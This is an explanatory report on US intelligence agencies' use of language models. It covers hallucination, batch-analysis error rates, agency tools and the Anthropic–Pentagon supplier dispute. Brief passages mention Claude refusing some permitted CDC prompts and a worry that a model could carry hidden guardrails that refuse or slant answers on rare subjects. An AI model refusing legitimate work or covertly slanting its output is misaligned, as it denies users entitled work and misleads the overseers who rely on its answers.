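# How intelligence agencies use language models for analysis, and who checks the results

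## Intelligence agencies, their reports and what a language model does

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible dangers, much of it in secret, and turn it into written assessments for government decision-makers. Agencies now use language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of that work. The models can translate and summarise documents, search archives and draft text. Officials may move troops because of an assessment, so it matters who checks a model's output before anyone acts on it. Most of the public record on the subject comes from the United States.

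The American intelligence agencies make up the intelligence community (IC), which has 18 members. *Members of the IC*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), groups them by their place in government. Two are independent agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and ODNI itself. Nine, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, belong to the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The other seven, including the FBI, belong to other departments.

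ODNI exists because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated them proposed such an office in its final report of July 2004. ODNI describes its core mission as integration, which means getting agencies that collect and analyse separately to work as one team. Its director (the DNI) heads the community, directs how it carries out its main budget and, according to ODNI's *What We Do*, serves as the president's principal adviser on intelligence. The director shares authority over 16 of the community's 18 members with the heads of their departments, such as the secretary of defense or the attorney general. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director on 28 July 2026. That day, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026), the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a fifth round of dismissals and put the reduction in staff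 at about 30 per cent within weeks.

### From raw reporting to finished intelligence

Officials describe their work as a cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five, leaving out evaluation, and gives the example of analysts using a satellite picture to count the aircraft at a foreign base.

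The same example can illustrate the whole cycle. A policymaker wants to know whether a country is preparing to attack its neighbour, and the agencies plan what they need to find out. A satellite photographs the base. A specialist counts the aircraft and writes a description of the picture. An analyst compares the description with intercepted calls, a source's account and last year's photographs, and judges what is happening, why, and what might come next. The judgment goes to the policymaker, who may well ask another question, and the agency reviews whether its answer was timely, accurate and free of bias. Critics have objected for years that real intelligence production is far more chaotic than this, but the cycle is still the usual way to describe it and is good enough to show where a language model fits in.

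Analysts receive raw reporting, which nobody has yet thoroughly examined and evaluated. Their work becomes finished intelligence after review and approval. The best-known example is the President's Daily Brief. The word "report" is used for both raw and finished material. The CIA, for example, calls a translated document an intelligence report even if nobody has checked whether the document is genuine. A language model makes the two easier to confuse because it can turn a hundred raw reports into one polished page in moments. That page may look like finished intelligence even if no analyst has assessed any of it under the intelligence community's analytic standards.

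This report often refers to two kinds of analysis. The first, threat modelling, means estimating who might cause harm, by what means, with what intention and how probably. (Software engineers use the same term for finding the weak points of a computer system.) If the airbase in the earlier example has forty aircraft where it used to have ten, an analyst can infer something about means but very little about intention. The increase is consistent with an attack, an exercise or a bluff, and the analyst has to say how likely each one is.

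In historical analysis, agencies examine past records to release them, to judge old assessments, or to learn something that bears on a present case. The investigations that followed the Iraq war are an example. RAND, an American research organisation, noted in a 2008 report that the Iraq inquiries dealt with what the United States had collected and how reliable its sources were, but that analysis was central too, including analysts' assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Old assessments are hard to judge. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, identifies three tests that intelligence communities have used: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision. Riehle finds none of them perfect. The first two can give opposite results, for example when a careful assessment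 turns out to be wrong.

### Classified networks and access

Secrecy rules determine which documents a person can see, and so which documents a model working for that person ought to see. The basic American rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets three levels of classification based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A person may read classified material only if an agency has found them eligible (this is the clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their current work. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. An agency that has received a classified document may pass it to another agency without asking the originator, provided the readers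 there meet the same conditions and the originator has not marked the document as requiring permission.

The documents travel over networks that the government keeps separate from the public internet and from each other. An older Department of War article, *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, describes the two that matter most here. The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret material, including "compartmented" information, which readers need both a clearance and a separate approval to see. SIPRNet carries material of lower classification.

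Officials also approve AI tools level by level. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of permitted tools in August 2026, but only for unclassified work. An analyst may not paste a Secret cable into it. Other parts of the department do use commercial models for classified work. Vincent (2026) described officials' plans to move that work from one supplier to others in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

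### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the program, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they run the program over an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. In post-training, they adjust the numbers further so that the program gives answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Neither stage produces a list of facts with their sources.

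This is why a model can produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that its sources do not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn.

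Their explanation starts with facts that follow no pattern. A program can learn spelling, because spelling has regularities, but nothing about a person's name reveals a birthday. To make the point exact, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with an easier task, sorting ready-made statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

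Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible but false ones. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and they argue that pretraining makes it small. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. In a related result, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

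Post-training could in principle fix this by teaching the model to output "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while a blank scores zero. Human raters also often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model. Confident guessing is a problem in intelligence work because an analyst's readers need to know how sure the analyst is.

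Whether anyone can eliminate hallucination is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it across all possible inputs. The proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the truth as hallucination, presumably including a refusal to answer, and it doesn't show how often mismatches occur on the questions people ask. The review also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, and that their stated confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, though intelligence questions seldom come in that form. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, so the birthday trial doesn't show how often a current one errs, but the incentive to guess will remain as long as developers reward guessing.

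Agencies mostly want answers about their own documents, which a commercial model's developer has never seen. The common solution is retrieval, in which a search program finds documents that seem relevant to a question and gives the model their text along with the question. The model itself doesn't change and uses the documents only for that question. Its answer can cite them, so a reader can open them and check. Training, by contrast, changes the numbers inside the model, and afterwards nobody can easily say which document lies behind a given sentence. Retrieval also suits access rules better, because the search can leave out documents the person asking may not see, whereas a model trained on secret files might reproduce parts of them for any user.

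Retrieval reduces unsupported statements but does not eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues extend their analysis to models that search. If the search misses the one document that matters, the model is back to guessing. The model may also misread text it has been given. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", in ten separate trials it answered either two or three, although the word was in the question and has only one D.

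### A chat and a batch run

How much such an error matters depends partly on whether anyone sees it. In a chat, an analyst reads the answer before deciding what to do with it. Reading is less thorough than checking, but an analyst who has followed a country for ten years will notice some mistakes at once, and can ask again or open the source.

Batch analysis removes that reader. Suppose a unit wants to find every mention of a drone shipment in 50,000 intercepted messages. A program sends each message to the model with the same instructions and writes the answers into a table. The analyst sees the table, or perhaps only the 300 rows that the model flagged. If the model errs on one message in a hundred, 500 rows are wrong, and nothing in the table marks them. An analyst who opens a flagged message may notice that it is a false alarm, but a shipment that the model overlooked will probably stay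 undetected, because nobody has a reason to open a message marked irrelevant. If the model misunderstands a slang word for "drone", it may also repeat the error in every message that uses the word.

### What the public record can establish

Nobody outside the agencies can watch them run a language model on classified material, so the evidence is indirect. Different kinds of evidence are useful for answering different questions.

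Official directives are the most reliable sources available. The list in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes ICD 203 on analytic standards and ICD 505 on artificial intelligence. A directive establishes what agencies must do, but not whether they do it, and it can go out of date. ODNI heads the list with a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". One likely source of change is NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as an effort to speed up the use of AI across the national security agencies while updating the rules that govern it.

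Speeches and interviews show what officials were willing to claim in public. They are often the only source for how many people use a tool or how much time it saves, but the officials usually have a programme to defend. Agency journals print more candid writing, including open scepticism about AI from practitioners. These essays carry a notice that the views are the author's own, so they are good evidence of practitioners' worries but not of agency policy. Press reports such as Vincent's and Tucker's can establish that an agency bought or dropped a product, and when. Their details about classified use rest largely on officials' accounts, which reporters have little means of testing.

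Researchers outside the agencies can count errors, repeat a trial and publish the method, as Kalai and colleagues did. They can show that a kind of error happens and why. But because they work with public models and unclassified questions, they can only suggest how often it happens inside an agency.

Audits should close that gap, because inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, can examine the real systems, but much of what they find also stays secret. For example, the public summary of the DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of DIA's Modernization of the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System* (2023) is two sentences long. It gives only the audit's objective and the date, 15 June 2023, on which the office issued its results in a classified report. The objective was to determine whether the Defense Intelligence Agency's management of JWICS, and its plan to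 modernise the network, would meet present and future needs.

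## Which AI tools the agencies use and who supplies them

### Tools in use

Osiris is the best-documented language-model tool in American intelligence. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise built it to search and summarise open-source material, which anyone can read or buy, such as foreign news and commercial databases. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across all 18 agencies used it. Osiris writes annotated summaries, and analysts can ask its chatbot follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that it ran on several commercial models, but he would not name their makers.

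Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, explains in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that other AI programs first process the incoming material, for example by transcribing and translating it, and the language model then summarises their output. An analyst who reads the summary is therefore at least two steps from the original, and if a program mistranslates a broadcast, the summary may well repeat the mistake in fluent English. Ewbank stresses that Osiris "does not produce analytic products". It helps specialists make sense of the material, but they make the assessment themselves.

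Both accounts are from 2024, and the CIA has since reorganised. In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), its director, John Ratcliffe, says Ewbank's old directorate has become a Directorate of Mission Systems with no open-source duties. He does not say which office took them over, or mention Osiris.

Before Osiris, in 2019, a contractor called Rhombus Power used generative AI, the broader family that includes language models, in a Defense Intelligence Agency project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The software wrote summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. According to Bajak, the project found twice as many companies in illegal or suspicious trade as analysts working without AI, and 400 per cent more people. Neither figure shows how many of those companies and people were actually trafficking, so they don't measure the software's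 accuracy.

In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, described two wider deployments. In ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), she mentions a chatbot already "deployed across the enterprise" and calls the use of AI applications in top-secret clouds a game changer. These clouds are computing centres that commercial companies run for the government, apart from the public internet. Gabbard did not name the chatbot, its supplier or its model, or say how many people used it. About a year earlier, in May 2024, Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Microsoft was then offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks but still needed accreditation for it.

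Gabbard also gave one of the few public figures for time saved. She said that reviewing 10,000 hours of media used to take eight people 48 hours, and that one person with AI tools can now do it in an hour. If each of the eight worked for all 48 hours, they spent 384 hours in total and covered about 26 hours of recordings per hour worked. Nobody can listen that fast, so the old method must have relied on sampling or searching too, and it presumably missed things. Gabbard gave no error count for either method, so it is unclear whether the new one misses more or less. She also gave none for the use of AI in declassifying files on the Kennedy assassinations, which she mentioned in the same talk.

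### Plans at the CIA and the NSA

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Another CIA official put the number at 137 in 2017, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. The increase is hard to interpret because the earlier total included programs that tag objects in video, and Defense One reported no breakdown of the later one. The later total may mix tools that every analyst uses with small trials.

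Ellis also announced AI "coworkers", assistants that the CIA intends to build into its analysts' software. No public source describes them as in use yet. Defense One gave the timetable as "coming years", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) as two years. The coworkers are meant to sort incoming material, flag trends, edit for clarity, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. Ellis expects that within a decade CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

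Ellis promised that a coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but helping to draft key judgments, one item on the list, is hard to reconcile with that promise. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and busy readers may read little else, so drafting them is more than clerical work. If the same model drafts a judgment and then compares it with the standards, the check may not be independent, and a misunderstanding in the draft could easily go unnoticed.

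The National Security Agency (NSA) has been vaguer. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was "looking at how to use" AI for triage, or sorting material so that people read the most important items first. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, he predicted that analysts would soon evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than with current methods, which can take days or weeks. He did not claim that such a system was already running. AI triage would be a form of batch analysis, with the same risk of overlooked messages.

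The NSA already uses AI for other purposes. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, lists language processing, searching for threats on computer networks and monitoring the agency's own analysts, and complains that the public knows little more than that. The agency also plans to expand its use of AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported on its part in a voluntary government programme for testing companies' models. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, described an overhaul that officials expected to begin in October 2026.

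### The CIA's AI-generated report

Ellis made one claim in the April speech about something the CIA had already done. According to Defense One, which had a journalist at the event, Ellis said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history. Eight days later, Semafor described the same report as "written without human involvement", but later in the article said only that it "may be" the first of that kind.

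Defense One's description covers more cases than Semafor's. An analyst who chooses a question, selects the sources, has a model write the text and then corrects every line has used AI to generate a report, and so has an office that runs a program on a timer and sends the result straight to readers. Semafor's phrase fits only the second case, and even there somebody decided to set the program up. Neither outlet quotes the sentence in which Ellis made the claim. Defense One's wording is safer because it claims less and fits better with Ellis's promise about analysts' thinking, but under that wording people could still have had very little to do with the text.

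The CIA also uses the word "report" for raw material, so the word doesn't show what kind of document this was. It might be a digest of foreign broadcasts, which would be a small step beyond what Osiris was doing in 2024, or an assessment of another government's intentions, which would be a large one. Neither account specifies the topic, the model, who reviewed the text, who received it, or whether the recipients knew how the CIA had produced it. Until the agency discloses at least who the reviewers were, nobody outside it can cite the episode as proof that it has removed people from the process or kept them in it.

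### How a model reaches a classified network

The clearest public account of how a commercial model gets onto government systems comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, filed against the Department of War in March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

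Anthropic needed clearance before it could support classified work, and a Pentagon security agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Cloud systems need their own authorisation, and the one Claude received in June 2025 covered only unclassified material, including sensitive material that the government controls. Anthropic then supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor, whose platform officials use. The cloud providers and the department test a new model's security and behaviour before anyone may use it operationally. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

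Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officials type into it. Engineers cannot patch a Claude model as they would ordinary software, so improving it means training a new model and repeating the tests. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

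This arrangement protects secrets but leaves the agencies with nearly all the work of finding errors. Suppose Claude Gov regularly misreads a dialect in intercepted messages. A company that could see the prompts might notice the pattern across thousands of requests, but Anthropic cannot see them, so it would learn of the problem only if an official noticed and reported it. The deployed model would keep making the mistake until a new one replaced it.

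### Faster procurement

The CIA has tried to shorten the wait for new technology. In the June 2026 speech, Ratcliffe said buying something for the whole agency had taken an average of up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The process often took three years or longer, and by then the technology was out of date. A new acquisition framework lets officials closer to the work make the decisions, and a new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. Ratcliffe reported nearly 400 acquisitions in six months.

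The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* reported that the agency had cut the time to adopt new technology from nearly three years to roughly six months. In the prepared text of his speech, however, Ratcliffe describes the CIA as only "moving towards" a goal of completing most acquisitions within six months. The 400 acquisitions don't show whether the CIA has reached that goal, because Ratcliffe did not say how many involved AI, how long each took, or whether six months includes the security assessment.

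Saving time on paperwork would not make the tools less reliable, but if the agency saved time on testing, analysts may be the first to discover how a model fails. Ratcliffe gave no figures on testing. He said that the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and that it could not wait for a risk-free approach.

### What suppliers may forbid

A company that sells a model usually attaches a usage policy, which lists things the customer agrees not to do with the model. Anthropic's policy for the Department of War was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026, according to Judge Lin's order, it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's decision. An analyst could have used Claude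 to analyze 50,000 intercepted foreign messages under this policy, but searching Americans' communications on the same scale might have breached it.

The policy was only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it could not have known of a breach unless somebody reported it.

Other suppliers seem to have accepted fewer conditions. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic in February 2026 that his department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A month earlier he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allegedly included a "safety layer". The only description of that layer in the court record is in a leaked memo by Dario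 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who dismissed it as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor and angry at the time, so his memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI's terms allow.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the department was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

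Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that depended on it, like the Department of War, had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and the formal designation followed within days. Half of the intelligence community belongs to the department, so the ban affected much intelligence work. But in April the NSA was starting to use Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, according to news reports the company submitted to the court.

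The department relied on two statutes, so two courts have heard the case. In California, Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

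The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the designation under the second statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, balancing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during an armed conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court as finding "ample support" for the label. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

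Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The case was still open that month. For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, regardless of the California case. Even if Anthropic wins completely, Claude might not return to classified networks, because Lin accepted that the department can choose its suppliers, and the department had already planned to move that work elsewhere.

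### The arguments over supplier limits

Hegseth mainly argues that an unelected company should not add its own limits, because the president and military commanders answer for operations and Congress sets the legal limits. Ellis made a similar point for the CIA in April, warning, without naming Anthropic, that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. That arrangement would work poorly in an emergency. The government also cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with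 its partners to fix the problem. Still, an analyst studying a foreign biological weapons programme could plausibly meet similar refusals.

The government's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product has held up less well. Michael first warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, the government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive already corrupted. Lawfare reported a related worry, that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to carry out its policies. This can't be dismissed entirely, because testers try only a sample of prompts and could miss a model that refuses or slants its answers on one rare subject. But the same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude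 was no riskier than any other "black box".

Anthropic defended its limits partly by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei told the department that the company's own training and testing had shown this. A developer knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not, so a supplier might also reasonably warn intelligence agencies that its model is weak at, say, estimating intentions. But a warning, unlike a prohibition, would let the department, which tests models itself, consider the advice and make its own decision.

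The argument about surveillance is stronger because it holds even if Claude does the task well. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Officials may lawfully hold more scattered records about Americans than any staff could read, but a model can read them all. "Any lawful use" is therefore a weak limit where the law does not yet address what AI can do. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more US-person information than its user intended. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

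Both sides overstate what these clauses do. A company that cannot see the prompts or switch off the model has no veto over operations, contrary to Hegseth's claim. For the same reason, its prohibition protects Americans only as far as officials honour it or an insider reports a breach. Supplier limits can keep a use out of a contract, but they do very little to check a model's output.

### The president's rules on suppliers

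While the lawsuits were under way, the president set a general policy. Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

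Claude Gov, as Lin described it, already meets the technical part of that requirement because Anthropic cannot access a deployed model. It is less clear whether a usage policy breaches the requirement. A clause that forbids mass surveillance does not physically prevent it, but an official could argue that a company able to sue over a breach has some capability to prevent use. The approval rule stops a supplier from quietly changing a model halfway through an analyst's project, but a supplier that discovers a serious fault also needs permission before correcting it.

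Under section 3(b), the DNI, the secretary of war and other agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers companies that work as subcontractors, as Anthropic did on some platforms. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

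The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), which the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote for its clients, singles out the clause and advises AI companies to watch how the policies become contract terms. The policies are broad and include rapid adoption and government control, but also a ban on unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, treats that ban as lip service. A company that keeps objecting to a use it considers unlawful could claim to be upholding one policy while officials accuse it of obstructing another.

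Section 4(a) is meant to make any single supplier easier to replace. It gave the secretary of war, the DNI and the heads of agencies with intelligence elements 120 days, until early October 2026, to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Having several suppliers reduces that danger, and an agency can also run two models on the same documents to see where they disagree. But each new model will make its own mistakes. Instructions that an analyst has tested on one model may give different results on the next, so the agency has to test the work again whenever it changes suppliers.

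## How a batch of documents is analysed

An agency that changes models and wants to retest its work has to know where in a batch run the errors arise. No intelligence agency has published its procedure, so the steps below are a reconstruction from published methods, mostly those of lawyers, social scientists and open-source investigators who face a similar task. An agency may well order the steps differently. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an NSA researcher describes the problem as having a very large pile of documents, some with important things in them and others completely irrelevant.

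Suppose a unit has 100,000 intercepted messages and captured files, and wants to know who is trading in drone parts.

### From an archive to a table

The unit first chooses the collection, starting with a question and several archives and ending with a list of documents, each with a fixed identifier. Later steps cannot restore what this one leaves out. If the traders moved to another messaging app in March and the archive doesn't cover that app, the results will show trade falling in March. Researchers make such cuts too, often without measuring the loss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people with language models at picking out research papers on what gaze means in social situations. The searches produced 5,291 records, and one researcher removed 4,160 of them, based on their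 titles alone, before the comparison began. The team did not measure how many useful papers were among those removed.

The unit then narrows the list to documents it may legally search for this purpose, which depends on clearances, need to know and the special rules on US-person information. If a forbidden document stays in, its contents may appear in a summary whose readers cannot tell where they came from. If the unit removes too much, the gap looks like an absence of evidence. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that people at the NSA give final approval that AI systems comply with the law. It is unclear whether they approve each batch or only the system as a whole.

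The unit then splits long files into passages, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and translates them if necessary. Splitting can separate "he will deliver them on Thursday" from the sentence that identifies him, and translation can turn a slang word for a drone into the name of an insect. The number of documents in each request also matters. Figalová and colleagues gave two models the same records, either in several files or all at once, and both models found fewer of the eligible papers when given everything at once.

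An analyst now writes one instruction, which the program applies unchanged to every passage. It defines what is relevant, lists the facts to extract, sets the format of the answer and explains how to handle doubtful cases. By the third message about engines that also fit lawnmowers, a human assistant would probably ask whether they count as drone parts. The model will decide each time, perhaps inconsistently, and nobody will know that the question came up. Figalová and colleagues let the models answer "unclear" and kept those records for a person to read in full.

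During extraction, the model receives each passage with the instruction and returns a table row containing a label, names, dates and ideally the words that support them. A simple program can catch mechanical failures, such as a missing row or a duplicated identifier, but not a wrong label. A second run of the same model may also produce a different table. When Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice under the same conditions on 1,131 records, the two runs disagreed on 94 of them, including 29 of the 316 papers that later proved eligible. Each run found about 83 per cent of the eligible papers, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed these differences.

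These choices add up before a person sees anything. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people who need clearances, spoke of using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the result to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The person who receives that result may have no reason to review the individual decisions behind it.

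### From the table to a summary

The unit next merges duplicates so that each person or event has one entry. Merging too readily combines two men with the same name into one person, while merging too little makes five reports that all repeat one informant look like five sources. Intelligence officers call the second mistake circular reporting, and it is more dangerous because it makes weak evidence look strong.

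Ranking the entries lets analysts read from the top, but they still have to decide where to stop. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) examined a generative tool that lawyers use to find documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. The tool offered only two workable cut-offs, one strict and one loose, and no principled way to choose between them. An older kind of program, which learns from people's decisions on 2,000 sample documents, performed about as well, let the user set the cut-off and ran in seconds on ordinary computers. Cormack and Grossman developed the older method, so they are not neutral, but their results suggest that a language model isn't always the best tool for sorting.

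Finally, the model turns the top entries into prose. It may add a claim that no entry supports, turn "may have shipped" into "shipped", or drop the one entry that contradicts the rest. Few studies have measured errors at this step. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in an open-source intelligence system. That system, which used retrieval, had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. If 4 per cent applied to each statement, a summary with 25 statements would contain one unsupported statement on average.

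The review also describes two tests of language models. In the first, GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72. In the second, models had to sort incoming material, search further and draft a report, as threat analysts do. None produced work on complex threat actors that analysts would accept. The second test is much closer to a batch run, so an agency that chose its model on multiple-choice scores could be badly disappointed.

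### Why rare documents cause false alarms

Precision and recall measure how well a model sorts documents by relevance. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the model flags. Both can differ greatly from overall accuracy when the base rate, the share of relevant documents in the collection, is low.

In the drone example, suppose that 1 per cent of the 100,000 documents are relevant. The model finds 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

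| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Irrelevant | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

Recall is 95 per cent, but precision is 32 per cent, because 950 of the 2,930 flagged documents are relevant. About two of every three documents the analyst opens are false alarms, although the model has sorted 98 per cent of the collection correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that flagged nothing would be right 99 per cent of the time. If half the documents were relevant, the same model's precision would be 98 per cent.

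Real figures can be worse. The legal tool that Cormack and Grossman examined sorted 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and judged 73 relevant. By the expert's judgments, the tool at its loose setting found 87.7 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 28.6 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the irrelevant documents. If both its success rate on relevant documents and its error rate on irrelevant ones stayed the same in a collection with only 1 per cent relevant, about 5 per cent of the documents it flagged would be relevant.

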